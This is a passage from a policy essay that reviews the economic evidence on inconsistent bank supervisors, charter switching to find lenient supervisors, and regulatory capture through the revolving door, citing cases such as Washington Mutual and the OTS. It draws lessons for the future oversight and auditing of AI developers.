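The effect on ratings is more than twice the usual gap between federal and state agencies. A larger effect would be expected in a crisis, when banks differ more and there are more losses to find. Banks under stricter supervision also paid shareholders less over the period, by about 1.4 percent of bank assets.

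Strict supervision made banks more likely to fail because examiners made them admit losses, and some then turned out to be insolvent. In the United States, a bank's failure is usually an official decision. Of the 557 commercial banks that have failed since 2000, all but 28 closed on a Friday, which suits the FDIC because it can transfer the bank to a buyer over the weekend.

The number of bank failures is a bad measure of supervision, and the cost of each failure is a better one. *Inconsistent Regulators* treats the higher failure rates of lenient states as a sign that leniency does harm, yet in the crisis strictness also raised the number of failures. Leniency and strictness can both have this effect if lenient supervisors let banks decay for years and strict ones close them promptly. But a weak local economy could also explain the higher failure rates in lenient states, if it caused banks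 to fail and made state agencies lenient, without the leniency causing any of the failures.

The estimate of that cost comes from only 116 failed banks and is on the edge of statistical significance. Correia and colleagues attribute at most a third of the saving to faster closure. They think strict examiners also closed banks that were in somewhat better shape, which lowers the average loss per failure without necessarily saving the FDIC money. Because more banks failed, the FDIC's total losses may not have fallen by 2013.

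The clearest drawback of stricter supervision is that banks lent less, both to businesses and for property. They also closed about 3 percent more of their branches. Some of the lost loans would only have kept insolvent borrowers going, but the rest would have gone to sound borrowers who needed credit in a recession. By the end of 2018 the difference in lending was no longer detectable.

Agarwal and colleagues found no effect of federal examinations on lending in the ordinary rotation. The results for the crisis probably differ because one harsh visit then led to others, whereas in calm years the softer supervisor returns within about 18 months.

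Correia and colleagues found that examiners recognize banks that are close to failing. About 30 percent of banks rated 5 failed within three years, compared with almost none of those rated 1 or 2. Over longer horizons, simple financial ratios predicted failure better than the ratings did. The researchers don't claim to know whether American supervision is too strict or too lenient overall.

### When the European Central Bank took over

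In the euro area, national authorities supervised all banks until November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of roughly 130 large ones, mostly those with over €30 billion in assets. National authorities kept supervising the rest. Both groups remained subject to the same rules.

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studies 43 German banks, 29 of which moved to ECB supervision. It measures strictness by the risk weight, a percentage that determines how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. The banks calculate risk weights with their own models, which supervisors have considerable discretion in approving.

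Many German companies borrow from several banks, so Haselmann and colleagues could compare the risk weights that two banks assigned to the same company in the same quarter. One bank had moved to ECB supervision and the other had not. A change in the company's finances would affect both risk weights. After the move, risk weights at the ECB-supervised banks rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the others. Losses on the loans did not change, so the loans had not become riskier.

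The supervisor's distance also mattered among the banks that moved to ECB supervision. The ECB supervises each bank with a team of its own staff and national officials, and the team's head cannot come from the bank's home country. Banks with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area had a few more foreigners on their teams. Their risk weights were about 2 points higher than those of banks of similar size and complexity without such subsidiaries.

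National supervisors apparently favored the large banks. Before 2014, those banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did on loans to the same company, although their losses on such loans were higher. The difference disappeared after the ECB took over supervision.

Haselmann and colleagues see this as a sign of self-interest, since large banks can lobby harder and offer better jobs. They found no favoritism toward troubled banks, which officials worried about the local economy would be expected to protect. This conflicts with the American result less than it seems to, because large banks also employ more people and finance more of a country's industry. A supervisor who cared only about the national economy might therefore go easy on them too. Bank size can't separate the two motives in either Germany or the United States.

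The ECB, the more distant supervisor, knew less than the national authorities. Haselmann and colleagues scored how well banks' models separated borrowers that defaulted from those that did not, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at banks that stayed with the national authorities and fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61, at the larger banks that moved to the ECB. The ECB made banks more cautious across the board without making them better at telling good loans from bad ones.

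The stricter treatment also moved risk to smaller banks, which took on more of the risky borrowers. Banks under the ECB cut their lending by about 10 percent relative to other banks lending to the same company. Companies that had relied on the large banks had lower sales and fewer employees afterward. However, Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, found that loan growth was steadier at banks under ECB supervision from 2010 to 2021.

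### What to expect where AI overseers overlap

From 2028, a large frontier developer will answer to California, New York and Illinois under similar laws, to the European Commission, and possibly to a federal body. The evidence from banking suggests that these regulators will judge the same conduct differently, and that those with the most to lose economically will be the most lenient.

State supervisors usually have more at stake in the success of their banks than federal supervisors do, and they tend to be more lenient. For AI, the supervisors with the most at stake may be California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, and perhaps the federal government, which wants American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. Illinois and New York have less at stake, and the Commission has the least, so it is likely to be the strictest. The federal government could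 therefore be more lenient than some states, the reverse of the usual pattern in banking. The gap between strict and lenient supervisors should widen if the AI industry starts shedding jobs.

Like auditors, overseers should differ most on judgments that resemble the management rating, and least on matters such as whether a developer reported an incident on time. Hiring more people will probably do little to close the gap if they lack training and experience. The German results suggest that the Commission will treat developers more evenly than an overseer close to them would, but will know less about each.

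Overlapping oversight helps when each overseer acts independently, because a developer that must satisfy all of them has reason to prepare for the toughest, which also benefits the others. It helps less when overseers take turns or rely on each other's work. Banks' ratings improved by 0.08 of a grade when the agencies began to alternate, with no sign that the banks had become safer. Illinois can already accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own. If it does, and the federal overseer is more lenient, reported problems should become rarer even if developers change nothing.

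Strict treatment of the largest developers could also push risky work toward smaller ones. The revenue threshold for the Illinois audits works much like the ECB's size limit. A company below the threshold could offer models or allow uses that the large developers had dropped.

Developers must report serious incidents to both California and New York, so researchers could test the main prediction by comparing what each state did after the same incident, such as asking questions, demanding changes or going to court. The prediction would be wrong if California responded as firmly as New York. There may be too few incidents for statistical analysis, and the states may keep some inquiries secret, so the first results will probably be a handful of cases compared one by one.

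## Do banks shop for lenient supervisors?

Some banks shop for lenient supervisors, though probably only a minority of those that switch. Banks that switch tend to get better ratings afterwards, and from 2007 to 2012 they failed more often than banks with the same rating that had not switched. It is less clear whether the new supervisors were competing for business or just didn't know the banks yet.

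### How a bank changes its supervisor

A bank's charter largely determines who supervises it, so a bank can change supervisors by switching between a national and a state charter. A state bank can also join or leave the Federal Reserve System, which changes its federal supervisor but not its state one.

A sound bank can switch supervisors without permission from the agency it is leaving, according to Rezende's *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014). Only the new agency has to agree, which typically takes 15 to 30 days, according to Rosen's *Switching primary federal regulators* (2005). Rosen counted 2,298 changes of federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003, about 85 a year. Roughly a third came with mergers, when two banks with different supervisors often had to settle on one.

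Most of the reasons banks give for switching charters are mundane. Fifth Third, one of the largest US banks, took a national charter in 2019 because it operated in many states and wanted a single examining agency. Small banks have mostly gone the other way. In the decade after the financial crisis, about 25 banks a year moved to state charters and about two a year to national ones, and Mullin quotes a law professor who thinks small banks like having a supervisor who answers the phone. Banks have switched in both directions in 2026. Legacy National Bank announced a move to an Arkansas charter and promised a stronger focus on the state (Talk Business & Politics, *Legacy Bank rebrands, seeks state charter*, 2026), while a New York community lender moved to a national charter in September (Banking Exchange, *Jeff Bank Moves Under OCC Supervision*).

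### Why agencies might compete

The OCC and the state departments depend largely on fees, so losing a single large bank can sharply reduce their revenue. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget. When the bank's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue. A department that loses that much has to cut staff or charge the remaining banks more, which gives them a reason to leave too.

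Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in the 1970s of a "competition for laxity" among agencies. In a theoretical analysis that Mullin describes, the economist John Weinberg reaches the same conclusion for agencies whose budgets cover the cost of examinations but not the cost of bank failures.

Letting banks choose their supervisors could also do some good. Rosen's *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (2001) compares several explanations for why banks switch, each of which predicts something different about the banks that do.

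| Explanation | Which banks should switch | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Banks taking on more risk | More risk, no extra profit |
| Useful specialization | Banks looking for a supervisor that suits their business | More profit for the risk, with a different pattern at each agency |
| Examiners who avoid effort | Banks changing their business, whether toward more risk or less | More profit for the risk |
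| Lower costs | No particular kind | Slightly more profit, same loans and risk |

The specialization argument comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that people choose among towns according to the services each offers. Banks might choose among agencies in the same way. The effort argument starts from the fact that a bank is more work to examine while it is changing its business. An examiner who wants what Rosen calls a quiet life can discourage the change with a worse rating or a demand for larger loss reserves, and the bank can escape by moving to another agency.

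### Rosen's case for letting banks choose

The 2001 study covers 1,522 switches between 1983 and 1999. Rosen divided each bank's loans into seven types and added up how much each type's share had changed over two years, in either direction. The quarter of banks whose loan mix had changed most were more likely than average to switch, and the quarter whose mix had changed least were less likely. Banks whose capital or bad loans had changed sharply also switched more often, even when they had become safer, which a race to the bottom would not explain.

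Banks' average return on equity rose from 9.98 percent in the year before they switched supervisors to 11.43 percent in the year after. Banks also seemed to sort themselves, with those expanding consumer lending tending to move to the OCC, those expanding commercial lending to the Federal Reserve, and those expanding construction lending to the FDIC.

The evidence about lazy examiners is indirect because the data don't record what examiners did. A bank with new owners might overhaul its loans and change its supervisor even if no examiner had opposed the changes. The sorting of banks among agencies is also ambiguous, because a bank that wants to make more construction loans might choose the agency that understands them best or the one that objects to them least, and the figures would look the same.

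In 2005 Rosen extended the data to 1977–2003 and excluded recently merged banks. Switching made little difference to profits before 1992. For banks that switched later, annual return on assets rose relative to similar banks by 0.21 percentage points, about a fifth of the average, from the year before the switch to five years after it. Their capital fell by 0.63 percent of assets over the same period, a sign of more risk. But switching banks failed no more often than their finances at the time of the switch predicted (1.46 percent over five years, against a prediction of 1.82 percent). Rosen concluded that competition among agencies had been beneficial.

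For the later years, when the benefits appeared, comparing failure rates is a very weak test. About 1,000 banks switched between 1992 and 2001, and 0.17 percent of them, at most two banks, failed within five years. Hardly any banks failed in that period, whoever supervised them. A bank can also earn more for years by taking risks that only show up in a downturn, and the failure data stop in 2004. The study makes it unlikely that switching led to quick collapses, but it can't show whether switchers were taking risks that would hurt them later.

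### Using fees to isolate the effect of a switch

Rezende studied whether switching charters improves a bank's rating, using examinations from 1993 to 2012 of banks with $20 million to $500 million in assets. In the raw figures, banks that switched got better ratings more often. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that had moved to a state charter. Among state banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating, compared with half of those that had moved to a national one.

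These comparisons could mislead. Agencies are supposed to turn away unsound applicants, so the banks that manage to switch may be healthier. Banks may also move to whichever agency appreciates their kind of business. To isolate the effect of switching, an economist needs an instrument, which is something that pushes some banks to switch but has nothing to do with their health. Rezende uses the fees that agencies charge.

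In the 2012 fee schedules he prints, for example, New York's fee jumped when a bank passed $50 million in assets, while the OCC's rose smoothly.

| Bank's assets | OCC's annual fee | New York's annual fee | Cheaper charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49 million | about $30,500 | about $13,000 | State, by $17,500 |
| $51 million | about $31,300 | about $36,700 | National, by $5,500 |

The two banks are nearly the same size and may be equally healthy, but they have opposite incentives. For a bank of this size with average profitability, $17,500 is about 4 percent of annual earnings.

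Rezende's instrument was the fees each bank would have paid under either charter if it had been rated 1 or 2 and had no affiliated national banks. He could not use actual fees, because agencies charge badly rated banks more. The calculated fees depend only on the bank's size, the agency and the year. Size might affect ratings directly, so he controlled for it with a smooth curve. The remaining variation in fees came from jumps and bends in the fee schedules, differences between states, and the OCC's yearly revisions.

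He then estimated two equations together, which in simplified form are:

switch = α·fees + a·X + u

bad rating = γ·switch + b·X + v

A bad rating is a 3 or worse, and X stands for the bank's size, finances, state and year. The terms u and v contain everything the data don't show, such as a weakness the managers know about but the accounts don't reveal. The method allows u and v to be correlated, so if hidden weakness makes banks both more likely to leave and more likely to be rated badly, the correlation accounts for that and γ measures only the effect of the switch.

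Fees influenced banks' choice of charter. When the fee gap moved against their current charter by one standard deviation, the share of national banks converting in a year rose from 1.59 to 2.22 percent, and the share of state banks from 0.26 to 0.89 percent. Switching cut the chance of a bad rating to almost zero, from 12 percent for a typical national bank and 14 percent for a typical state bank. A simpler model without the fees gave smaller effects, from 12 to 5 percent for national banks and from 13 to 4 percent for state banks. Hidden weakness was more common among switchers, which contradicts the idea that they got better ratings because they were sounder.

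The method assumes that fees affect ratings only by making banks switch. This assumption could fail if agencies that charge more can also afford more or better examiners. For the states, Rezende had only the 2013 fee schedules and applied them to all twenty years, which adds error. A more serious weakness is that this kind of model can estimate γ from its assumptions about the shape of u and v, even without an instrument. He acknowledges that those assumptions, not the fees, explain most of the difference between his two sets of results. I would trust the direction of the effect much more than the estimate that a bad rating nearly disappears.

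### Generous supervisors or uninformed ones

Ratings improved after switches in both directions, so state agencies' usual leniency can't fully explain the improvement. Rezende thinks the results are consistent with agencies competing for banks by rating newcomers leniently, but he does not claim that they do so on purpose.

The new supervisor may know less about the bank. State banks rated 1 that switched to a national charter were only about half as likely to keep that rating as those that stayed. Ratings seem to drift toward 2, the most common rating, as they would if examiners hadn't yet learned what is unusual about a bank. An agency trying to please newcomers would have little reason to take away their top ratings, although losing a 1 does a bank little harm.

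Two failed banks fit this account. The OCC gave Vineyard Bank a rating of 2 before the bank returned to a national charter in 2006. An OCC official later told auditors that the examiners had not known about some of the steps Vineyard's previous supervisors had taken to address its problems. Silverton Bank switched to a national charter in August 2007 with a 2, although OCC examiners had already found significant weaknesses. Its next full examination came 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, past the 12-month limit, and its rating went straight from 2 to 5. Both banks gained time by switching, whether or not the OCC intended this, and both failed in 2009.

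### How both findings can hold

If switching charters inflates a bank's rating, switchers should fail more often than other banks with the same rating, and Rezende also found that they did. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had changed charter in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012. Among banks rated 2, they were about 50 percent more likely to fail. In a statistical model that also controls for the banks' finances, a bank with a recent switch had a 0.74 percent chance of failing in a given year, compared with 0.27 percent for a bank without one.

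Rezende's result seems to contradict Rosen's because the two economists compared switchers with different banks. Suppose a bank deserves a 3 and would get one from its old supervisor, but its new supervisor gives it a 2. Its chance of failure hasn't changed, so it is as likely to fail as banks in similar financial condition but more likely to fail than other banks rated 2. When Rezende left ratings out of his model, he could no longer be confident that switchers were riskier.

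Their results on failure also differ less than their conclusions do. In one of Rosen's tests, the odds of failing within five years were about twice as high for banks that switched after 1991 as for other banks with similar finances. His explanation is that switching had made these banks more profitable. They failed more often than other banks with such high profits, but not more often than they would have failed with their old, lower profits. That may be right, but it rests on at most two failures, so the banks that went through the 2008 crisis are better evidence.

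Neither economist claims that switching supervisors causes banks to fail. Both studies could also miss much of the harm, because agencies may go easy on the banks they already supervise in order to keep them. Comparing banks that switched with banks that stayed can't detect leniency that both groups receive.

### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008. Its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget, according to the *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) at a Senate hearing on the role of regulators in the financial crisis.

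Year after year from 2004, OTS examiners reported that the bank was making home loans without following its own standards. The bank promised to improve and didn't, and the OTS kept the bank's rating at 2 until February 2008. It then downgraded the bank to 3, but accepted a private resolution by the bank's board instead of imposing the public agreement that OTS policy required.

The FDIC pressed the OTS to rate Washington Mutual a 4. The OTS had refused for months to give an FDIC examiner a desk at the bank and had resisted letting him read its loan files. *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, reports that the OTS agreed to the 4 seven days before the bank failed. The bank's insurance premiums depended on the OTS's ratings, so the FDIC could not charge more for the risks its own staff had noticed.

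Levin suggested that the fees partly explained the OTS's reluctance. He cited a 2007 email in which its director, John Reich, called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent", but the email doesn't prove that money was the reason. The lead examiner gave another reason in 2005, when he wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that wasn't losing money. The Offices of Inspector General recommended that the OTS keep its own record of whether banks fixed their problems, and that recommendation didn't concern the fees.

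Washington Mutual got lenient treatment without changing supervisors. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched from the OCC to the OTS in 2007. By some accounts, the OTS attracted such firms with lax oversight because its fee income was shrinking. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010.

### What the law now stops

Colonial Bank in Alabama shows what the current limits were meant to prevent. In August 2007 OCC examiners found serious risks in its loans and management. The agency was preparing a downgrade and a cease-and-desist order when Colonial obtained a state charter in June 2008. The OCC believed its findings had prompted the move. Colonial failed in August 2009, one of the largest bank failures of the crisis.

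In July 2009 the FFIEC announced that its members would not consider requests to switch supervisors if the bank faced serious enforcement actions. Congress put a similar rule into Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) explains that a bank may not switch between state and national charters while it is under a formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding about a significant matter.

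A bank can get an exception if the new agency writes a plan for fixing the problem and the old agency doesn't object within 30 days. The three agencies expected exceptions to be rare and to go mostly to banks that had largely solved their problems or had new owners or managers. A bank that converts keeps its old rating and any corrective program still in force.

In May 2026 the Federal Reserve allowed such an exception when it announced that it did not object to a national charter for United Texas Bank of Dallas, which was under one of its enforcement actions (Federal Reserve, 2026). Bankers Digest's *United Texas Bank Nurtures a Digital Future with Conversion to National Charter* lists the bank's gains, including full trust powers, custody of digital assets and services for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Governor Michael Barr dissented, calling the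 bank's problems with money-laundering controls quite serious and saying he saw no compelling case for an exception (Federal Reserve, 2026). The bank's commercial reasons for converting may well be sincere, but they would have been just as good after it had satisfied the enforcement order.

The law doesn't apply when a state bank joins or leaves the Federal Reserve System, and such moves made up more than a third of the switches in Rosen's data for 1983 to 1999. It probably would not have stopped Colonial either, since the OCC had not yet issued its order when the bank switched. The 2009 policy also covers actions that an agency is still considering, and Section 612 requires the old agency to warn the new one about them.

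Economists don't seem to have measured whether the limits work. Few banks rated 3 or worse changed charter even between 2003 and 2006, so a ban on switching by troubled banks can't have stopped many switches. The switchers that failed unusually often in Rezende's data had ratings of 1 or 2, and most banks with those ratings could switch today. Keeping a bank's old rating in place after a switch should help more, but only until the new supervisor first examines the bank. Repeating Rezende's study on conversions since 2010 would show whether ratings still improve after a switch.

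### When AI developers would shop

Since changing auditors is easier than changing charters, AI developers are likely to shop mainly among auditors.

A few features of an audit regime would make shopping more likely:

- The developer can change auditors at any time without giving a reason, even when the current auditor is about to report a serious problem.
- The new auditor doesn't have to read the old one's findings, so the developer gets the fresh start that Vineyard got.
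- One client provides a large part of the auditor's income. With so few frontier developers, a specialist firm could easily depend on one of them for much more than the 12 to 15 percent that Washington Mutual paid.
- The auditor loses little if a model it approved later causes harm.

Shopping among jurisdictions should be rarer for AI developers than for banks, because a developer can't escape the Illinois law by moving its offices. Banks can pick their location, and Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' choice of which state to enter was related to how lenient that state's supervisors were. AI developers' main opportunity to shop is the Illinois provision on equivalent federal rules.

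Auditors would probably also become gentler with clients they were afraid of losing, and counting how often developers switch auditors would not reveal this. If one developer leaves after a harsh report, other audit firms learn that harsh reports can lose them clients.

A public register could reveal most of the rest if it recorded who audited each developer and when, the reason for any change of auditor, the fee as a share of the auditor's revenue, and the number of material deviations in each report. It should also list the firms that a developer approached but didn't hire, since a developer can ask several auditors how they would treat a problem and then choose the most lenient. A companion rule modeled on Section 612 could bar a developer from changing auditors while a serious finding was unresolved, unless the old auditor agreed.

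The prediction is that developers will be more likely to change auditors in the two years after a critical report than after a clean one, and that the new auditors will list fewer material deviations. The prediction would be wrong if neither happened. Even if both happened, the new reports could list fewer deviations because the developers had fixed their problems, so researchers should also check whether developers that switched went on to report more serious incidents than others with equally clean audits. The most useful comparison would be with developers that were forced to switch, for example because their audit firm closed. Their new reports would show how much verdicts change when developers aren't shopping for a lenient auditor.

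## Do examiners come to favor the banks they supervise?

Some examiners probably do, but there is little evidence that they do so in the hope of a job at a bank, the motive critics suspect most. Economists who looked for effects of this motive mostly found the opposite of what critics would expect. Very few studies have tested other motives on bank examiners.

### What counts as capture

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FDIC in *Bank Supervision* (2020). The report counts a regulator as captured only when it serves private interests at the public's expense because of something the interested parties did. Under this definition, an examiner who spares a bank to protect local jobs is not captured if the bank did nothing to influence that decision, and neither is an examiner who missed the problem.

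Many writers use "capture" more loosely, for any drift toward the interests of the supervised firms. The looser sense suits a study of reliability better, because an examiner who gradually adopts the managers' view of a bank's problems will misjudge the bank whether or not anyone intended it.

- **Hope of a job.** An examiner may go easy on a bank that might hire her. Small banks have fewer jobs to offer, but GAO notes that law and consulting firms may offer jobs on behalf of their banking clients.
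- **Former employment.** Someone who used to work at a bank may still have friends there, or share its managers' idea of what is risky. The FDIC keeps new staff away from matters involving their old bank for a year, though it lets them keep bank shares they already owned.
- **Social closeness.** Bankers can make friendly meetings pleasant and hostile ones miserable, and some have enough status to impress or intimidate an examiner. This should matter most at the largest banks, where the same team works all year.
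- **Dependence on information.** Examiners get most of their facts from the bank. One who antagonizes the managers may get slower and thinner answers, and so has a practical reason to stay on good terms.
- **Political pressure.** Politicians appoint the heads of most supervisory agencies, and bankers can lobby politicians.

An agency's fear of losing fees is a further route, but it works on the agency rather than the individual.

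### Two theories of the revolving door

Staff move between supervisors and banks in both directions, and economists have two main theories of how the prospect of a move affects examiners.

In the "quid pro quo" theory, examiners are lenient in return for a job later. In the "regulatory schooling" theory, banks hire former examiners for their knowledge of the rules, so examiners gain from mastering difficult rules and enforcing them strictly. Zheng's legal article *The revolving door* describes a similar idea, in which regulators use strictness to show their ability to future employers.

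Even if the schooling theory is right, examiners have a reason to favor complicated rules, including ones that do nothing to make banks safer, because complicated rules make their knowledge more valuable.

| Observation | If examiners trade leniency for jobs | If banks pay for knowledge and skill |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leaving for the private sector when enforcement is heavy | Fewer | More |
| Staff joining the agency when enforcement is heavy | No clear prediction | More |
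| Enforcement against a bank before it hires a former supervisor | Lighter | Not lighter |
| The bank's risk after the hire | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
| The bank's share price when it announces the hire | Up | Up |

The share price can't separate the theories, since investors should welcome either a favor or a useful expert.

Officials at other agencies do seem to have traded favors for jobs. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) cites a 1986 study of the commissioners who regulate American broadcasting and telecommunications, which found that those who later joined the industry shifted their votes toward it in their final year. GAO cites a 2018 study which found that patent examiners granted weaker patents to clients of law firms in the regions where the examiners later went to work. Both studies link individual officials' decisions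 to their next jobs, which nobody seems to have done for bank examiners.

### Where bank regulators come from and go

Lucca and colleagues used profiles that people had posted on a professional networking site to trace 34,064 careers from 1988 to 2013. Each career included time at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the OTS or a state banking department.

People moved between regulators and the private sector less often than is commonly assumed. In a typical year, about 9 percent of employed people in the sample moved in one direction or the other. In a comparison group who had never worked for a regulator, about 20 percent changed jobs each year.

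Regulators lost more people in booms, when private employers were hiring, and fewer in recessions. Many more people joined after the 2008 crisis, when Congress gave supervisors more to do. The median stay was six years, but people with a master's degree, a law degree or a doctorate left about two years sooner than others. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with only about 64 percent of those who started in 2008.

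To compare the two theories, Lucca and colleagues counted severe public enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, by each federal agency in each state and year. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left for private jobs where and when enforcement was heavy, but slightly more did. More people also joined the regulators, and the link between arrivals and enforcement was about six times as strong as the link for departures. Both results held when the researchers compared states in the same year. They fit the schooling theory, as do the job moves of state examiners in *Inconsistent Regulators*.

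Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve". About 60 percent of the profiles they collected came from the Federal Reserve, whose staff include many people who never examine a bank. They also counted moves to any private employer, not only to banks. Most importantly, the test works on averages. An agency can issue more orders in a year when one of its examiners gives a future employer a rating of 2 instead of 3, and the figures would still look like schooling. The test can reject the idea that banks generally avoid hiring staff from strict agencies, but it provides very little evidence on whether some examiners do favors.

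### Banks that hire former supervisors

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, followed executives and board members at American financial companies from 2001 to 2015 and identified those who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC or one of three regulators of financial markets. Of the 994 listed firms in their sample, 31 percent had at least one such person on the board or in senior management, according to Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*.

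When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its shares rose 0.6 percent more than its industry's, or $30 million for a bank worth $5 billion. Other changes among the top three executives produced no such gain on average. Former regulators also earned a salary premium, so investors and employers both valued them.

The better evidence is how the firms changed after the hire. In the following quarter, firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. Firms also borrowed less and paid lower dividends. Shive and Forster did not find these changes when a firm hired someone from an agency that didn't regulate it, or an executive with no regulatory background. The effects were mostly stronger for hires from bank supervisors, whose main concern is risk, than for hires from market regulators.

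These findings are consistent with firms hiring former regulators for their expertise in managing risk, perhaps because a supervisor had told them to. They don't prove that the new executives made the firms safer, because a board that has already decided to take less risk may hire a former regulator as part of that plan. One of the study's own checks is consistent with this explanation. When a firm's chief executive was elected to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank, the firm gained a regulatory connection without hiring anyone, and its risk did not fall.

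Shive and Forster also looked for lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before and after each hire and found little evidence of either. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, they conclude only that any trade in favors "is not flagrant", because they could see only the actions that regulators had made public. Their sample consists of people senior enough to become executives, and few of the lead examiners who visit small banks do.

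Research on other regulators has produced similar findings. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that officials who move through the revolving door issue more enforcement actions than other officials. Zheng's survey of the research found either no conclusive sign of capture or signs of more aggressive regulation.

The revolving door may also help some firms more than others. Brezis and Cariolle studied 20 of the biggest American banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and connections that officials acquire in office. Such hires could leave the largest firms better equipped than their rivals to deal with a supervisor, even one that is strict on average.

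### Supervisors who used to be bankers

People also move from banks to supervisors, and Europe has the best data on this. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2026) covers the careers of 185 executive board members at 13 national supervisors in the ten largest EU economies from 2002 to 2019. Nearly 40 percent had worked in finance, and about a quarter had been managers there. Countries differed a great deal. In Spain and Sweden, former bank managers made up roughly half of the board members with management experience, while the Bank of Italy promoted almost everyone from within.

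The researchers then looked at how the shares of 42 listed banks moved when their national supervisor announced a new board member. On average, prices barely moved, even when the new member came from finance. But in 19 appointments the new member had once worked for one of the banks, and the former employer's shares rose by about 0.5 percent on the day and 0.85 percent over two days.

Colonnello and colleagues think investors expected the connected bank to benefit from its closeness to the new supervisor. Their best argument is that competing banks in the same country lost value around the same dates. A supervisor who was merely more competent should have affected all the country's banks in much the same way. Investors also responded more when the appointee had worked in banking within the previous five years.

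However, the gain had vanished five days after the announcement. A share price should reflect all the profits investors expect, so if they had believed the banks would be favored, the rise should have lasted. Either investors changed their minds within a week or the rise was partly chance, which is plausible with 21 observations. The study found no robust link between the share of board members from finance and how much capital banks held or how fast they grew, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Share prices reflect what investors expect of a supervisor, and nobody has checked whether these board members actually treated their old banks more gently.

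Of 41 board members from finance who had left by 2019, 23 took private jobs, all in the financial sector, but only one returned to a bank that had employed them before. Politicians appoint most board members, and many countries try to limit political influence through long fixed terms and rules against dismissal. The data don't show whether those protections work.

### Accounts from inside the agencies

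Evidence on social closeness between examiners and banks comes mainly from people's accounts, because career statistics can't measure it. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to examine what its supervisors had got wrong before the financial crisis. His report described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly. It also said a number of people thought supervisors showed banks "excessive deference" and were less forceful as a result.

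In a footnote, Beim quoted a supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." He later told a journalist that senior officers had asked him to remove the quotation without giving a reason, and that he had refused (PropertyCasualty360, *Inside the New York Fed*, 2014).

The report became famous in 2014, when a broadcast connected it with Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed had dismissed. Beim (2014) told the Senate that he had known nothing about Segarra when he gave the interview, so his report is not evidence for or against her account.

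Beim had unusual access, and his informants had little reason to flatter their employer. But they were explaining a disaster in hindsight, and one remark in a footnote can't show how common the problem was. His main complaint, that supervisors were slow and afraid to speak up, may also have more to do with the agency's own hierarchy than with anything the banks did. That problem would need a different remedy from capture.

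GAO's review of the FDIC is more systematic, but it tested the agency's defenses against capture, not whether capture had happened. GAO staff interviewed 44 people who worked on examinations and read the files of two large and eight small banks.

The FDIC's rules looked sensible, but staff did not always follow them. The examination plans for the eight small banks listed 48 high-risk areas, and the final reports discussed 41 of them. All seven omissions were at two banks, where the files nevertheless stated that examiners had followed the plan. One of these banks had three high-risk areas under sensitivity to market risk, none of which the report discussed, and its rating for that component had just improved from 2 to 1. The FDIC replied that reports focus on problems, so the examiners may have checked those areas and found nothing wrong, but the files did not show whether they had.

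GAO also looked at five serious criticisms that FDIC managers had marked as resolved. In two cases the bank had only promised to act. The FDIC deleted most working papers on healthy banks after one examination cycle, which would have made a long-running pattern of favors hard to reconstruct.

The most revealing gap was that the FDIC did not ask departing lead examiners where they were going. Its policy requires a review of a lead examiner's working papers when she takes a job at a bank she examined in the previous 18 months. But the agency had stopped collecting information on examiners' destinations in 1993, and it introduced the reviews in 2004. A separate law bars senior examiners from joining a bank for one year after supervising it, but at the FDIC it applies to few examiners other than the heads of large-bank teams. GAO counted four departures under that rule in two and a half years.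 The lead examiners of small banks, who conduct most of the agency's examinations, could join a bank the week after rating it.

The agency has since fixed much of this. According to GAO, it now surveys departing examiners about their plans, keeps working papers for three cycles and has a senior manager sign off when a criticism is closed. But it declined to require staff to document how examiners had dealt with each high-risk area. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), an earlier GAO review, found that the OCC had no policy of checking its conflict-of-interest data when choosing an examination team.

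### Where the case for capture is weak

The statistical studies mostly cover executives, board members and agency staff in general, rather than the lead examiners who propose ratings. They also measure public enforcement, but an examiner who favored a bank would more likely give it a lenient confidential rating or leave out a criticism.

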